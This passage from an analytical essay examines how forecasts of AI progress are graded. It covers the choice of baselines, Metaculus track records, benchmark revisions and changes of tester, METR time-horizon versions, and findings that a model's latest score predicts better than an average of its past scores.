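The group graded its own work, but the result was unflattering enough that bias seems a minor concern. The larger problem is that the group compared progress only with the scenario. If progress was 65% of the predicted gain, the scenario was off by 35% of that gain. A forecast of no change would have been off by 65%, so the scenario did better than that. But a trend that projected anything between 30% and 100% of the predicted gain would have been more accurate than the scenario. If progress was 75% of the predicted gain, that range is 50% to 100%.

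These figures are only illustrative, because the pace is an average over several quantities. The scenario did much worse on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so it missed by 10.5 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points.

The grading does not compare the scenario's predictions with a trend for each quantity, drawn from data available in spring 2025. Without that comparison, it shows that the scenario's authors were right to expect rapid progress and somewhat overestimated it, but not that they knew anything beyond what the trends would have shown.

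### Records compared with chance

The older record on AI forecasts has the opposite problem, a baseline that is too easy to beat. In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its settled questions about AI. On 64 yes/no questions, the community's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207, and a version weighted toward forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Metaculus compared both with 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%, which gives skill scores of 17% and 27%.

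On 88 questions with numerical answers, the Metaculus community had a CRPS of 0.096. A baseline that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range of answers did worse, at 0.172. Metaculus had rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1, so a forecast that put all its probability on the latest known value would score its average distance from the outcome. If that distance was less than 9.6% of the range, repeating the latest value would have beaten the community. Metaculus did not make that comparison, so the record shows that the forecasts contained useful information but not that the community anticipated anything.

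Open Philanthropy (2023) looked at 69 settled questions from a Metaculus tournament with prize money. About 70% of the final forecasts did better than an even spread of probability, which is again a low bar. More informatively, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

The pattern held only partly in 2025. The survey's respondents were again too low on Cybench and OSWorld, but too high on SWE-bench Verified. Raising every benchmark forecast because of the earlier record would have improved some and worsened others. Nearly all of these results date from before or just after ChatGPT appeared, so they are better treated as history than as a guide to how forecasters do now.

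The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions, reports a self-graded hit rate of 53% on 59 forecasts since 2018. The forecasts had no probabilities, and the hit rate has no baseline. One successful forecast was that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. To judge how much credit that deserves, a scorer would need to know how often takeovers of that size fail.

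### When the measurements change

Scorers of AI forecasts, like scorers of economic forecasts, also have to deal with revised data. Epoch AI first reported the 2025 result for OSWorld as 66.3% and then corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The benchmark's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% come from different tests.

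FrontierMath's content stayed the same, but the organization running the tests changed. OpenAI itself measured o3's 24%, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 had scored at most 18.7%. Part of any difference between such figures therefore comes from the change of tester. The 18.7% would not be a fair baseline for January 2025, because respondents then had only OpenAI's figure.

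Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizons using the seven models that had results on both. Differences between models were larger on the new version, with an estimated slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 4 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 5.3 on the new one. Someone who had forecast a fourfold rise in the old units could therefore appear too cautious only because the measure had changed.

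Seven models are too few for a precise conversion. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models. As a simple safeguard, the question could specify which version will be used to resolve it, and METR or the tournament could keep testing a few models on both versions.

Several time-horizon forecasts may also share the same measurement error. In Costa's sample of 71 numerical results on AI progress, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Costa did not try to sample every source, so the true share may be lower, but forecasters rely heavily on this series. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project used METR's series as the basis for its original model of when AI could replace human programmers. If METR's tasks overstate or understate progress in general, two forecasts that fit its chart do not confirm each other.

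Even within one version, equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a model in which a task's difficulty for AI could rise unevenly with the time the task takes a person. They found that difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

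A model that improved at a steady rate would pass through the easy stretch quickly and then appear to slow down. A trend fitted to that stretch would predict too much later growth, and a forecaster who expected less would seem to have foreseen a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted models' success on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's did, which is a good reason to prefer it. They do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially. But 29% of the human times are experts' estimates rather than timings of people who completed the tasks, so the horizontal scale is also uncertain.

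In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found that averaging all of a model's past scores to get a steadier baseline makes predictions worse than using its latest score alone. They tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions, on tasks such as classifying patents or answering questions about the news, and predicted each model's score on the next period's questions from its scores on earlier ones. Compared with averaging, using only the latest score cut the average error by about a third with yearly data and a fifth with monthly data.

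The models in this study stayed the same while the questions became newer, whereas most AI forecasts concern the best score that any new model will reach. The case against the historical mean is even stronger for those forecasts, because the mean includes models that newer ones have far surpassed. Thomas and colleagues also found that with monthly data, every method that considered how past scores had changed did better than repeating the latest score, which supports reporting a trend beside the persistence forecast. Scores also lose predictive value quickly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available result was twelve months old instead of one.
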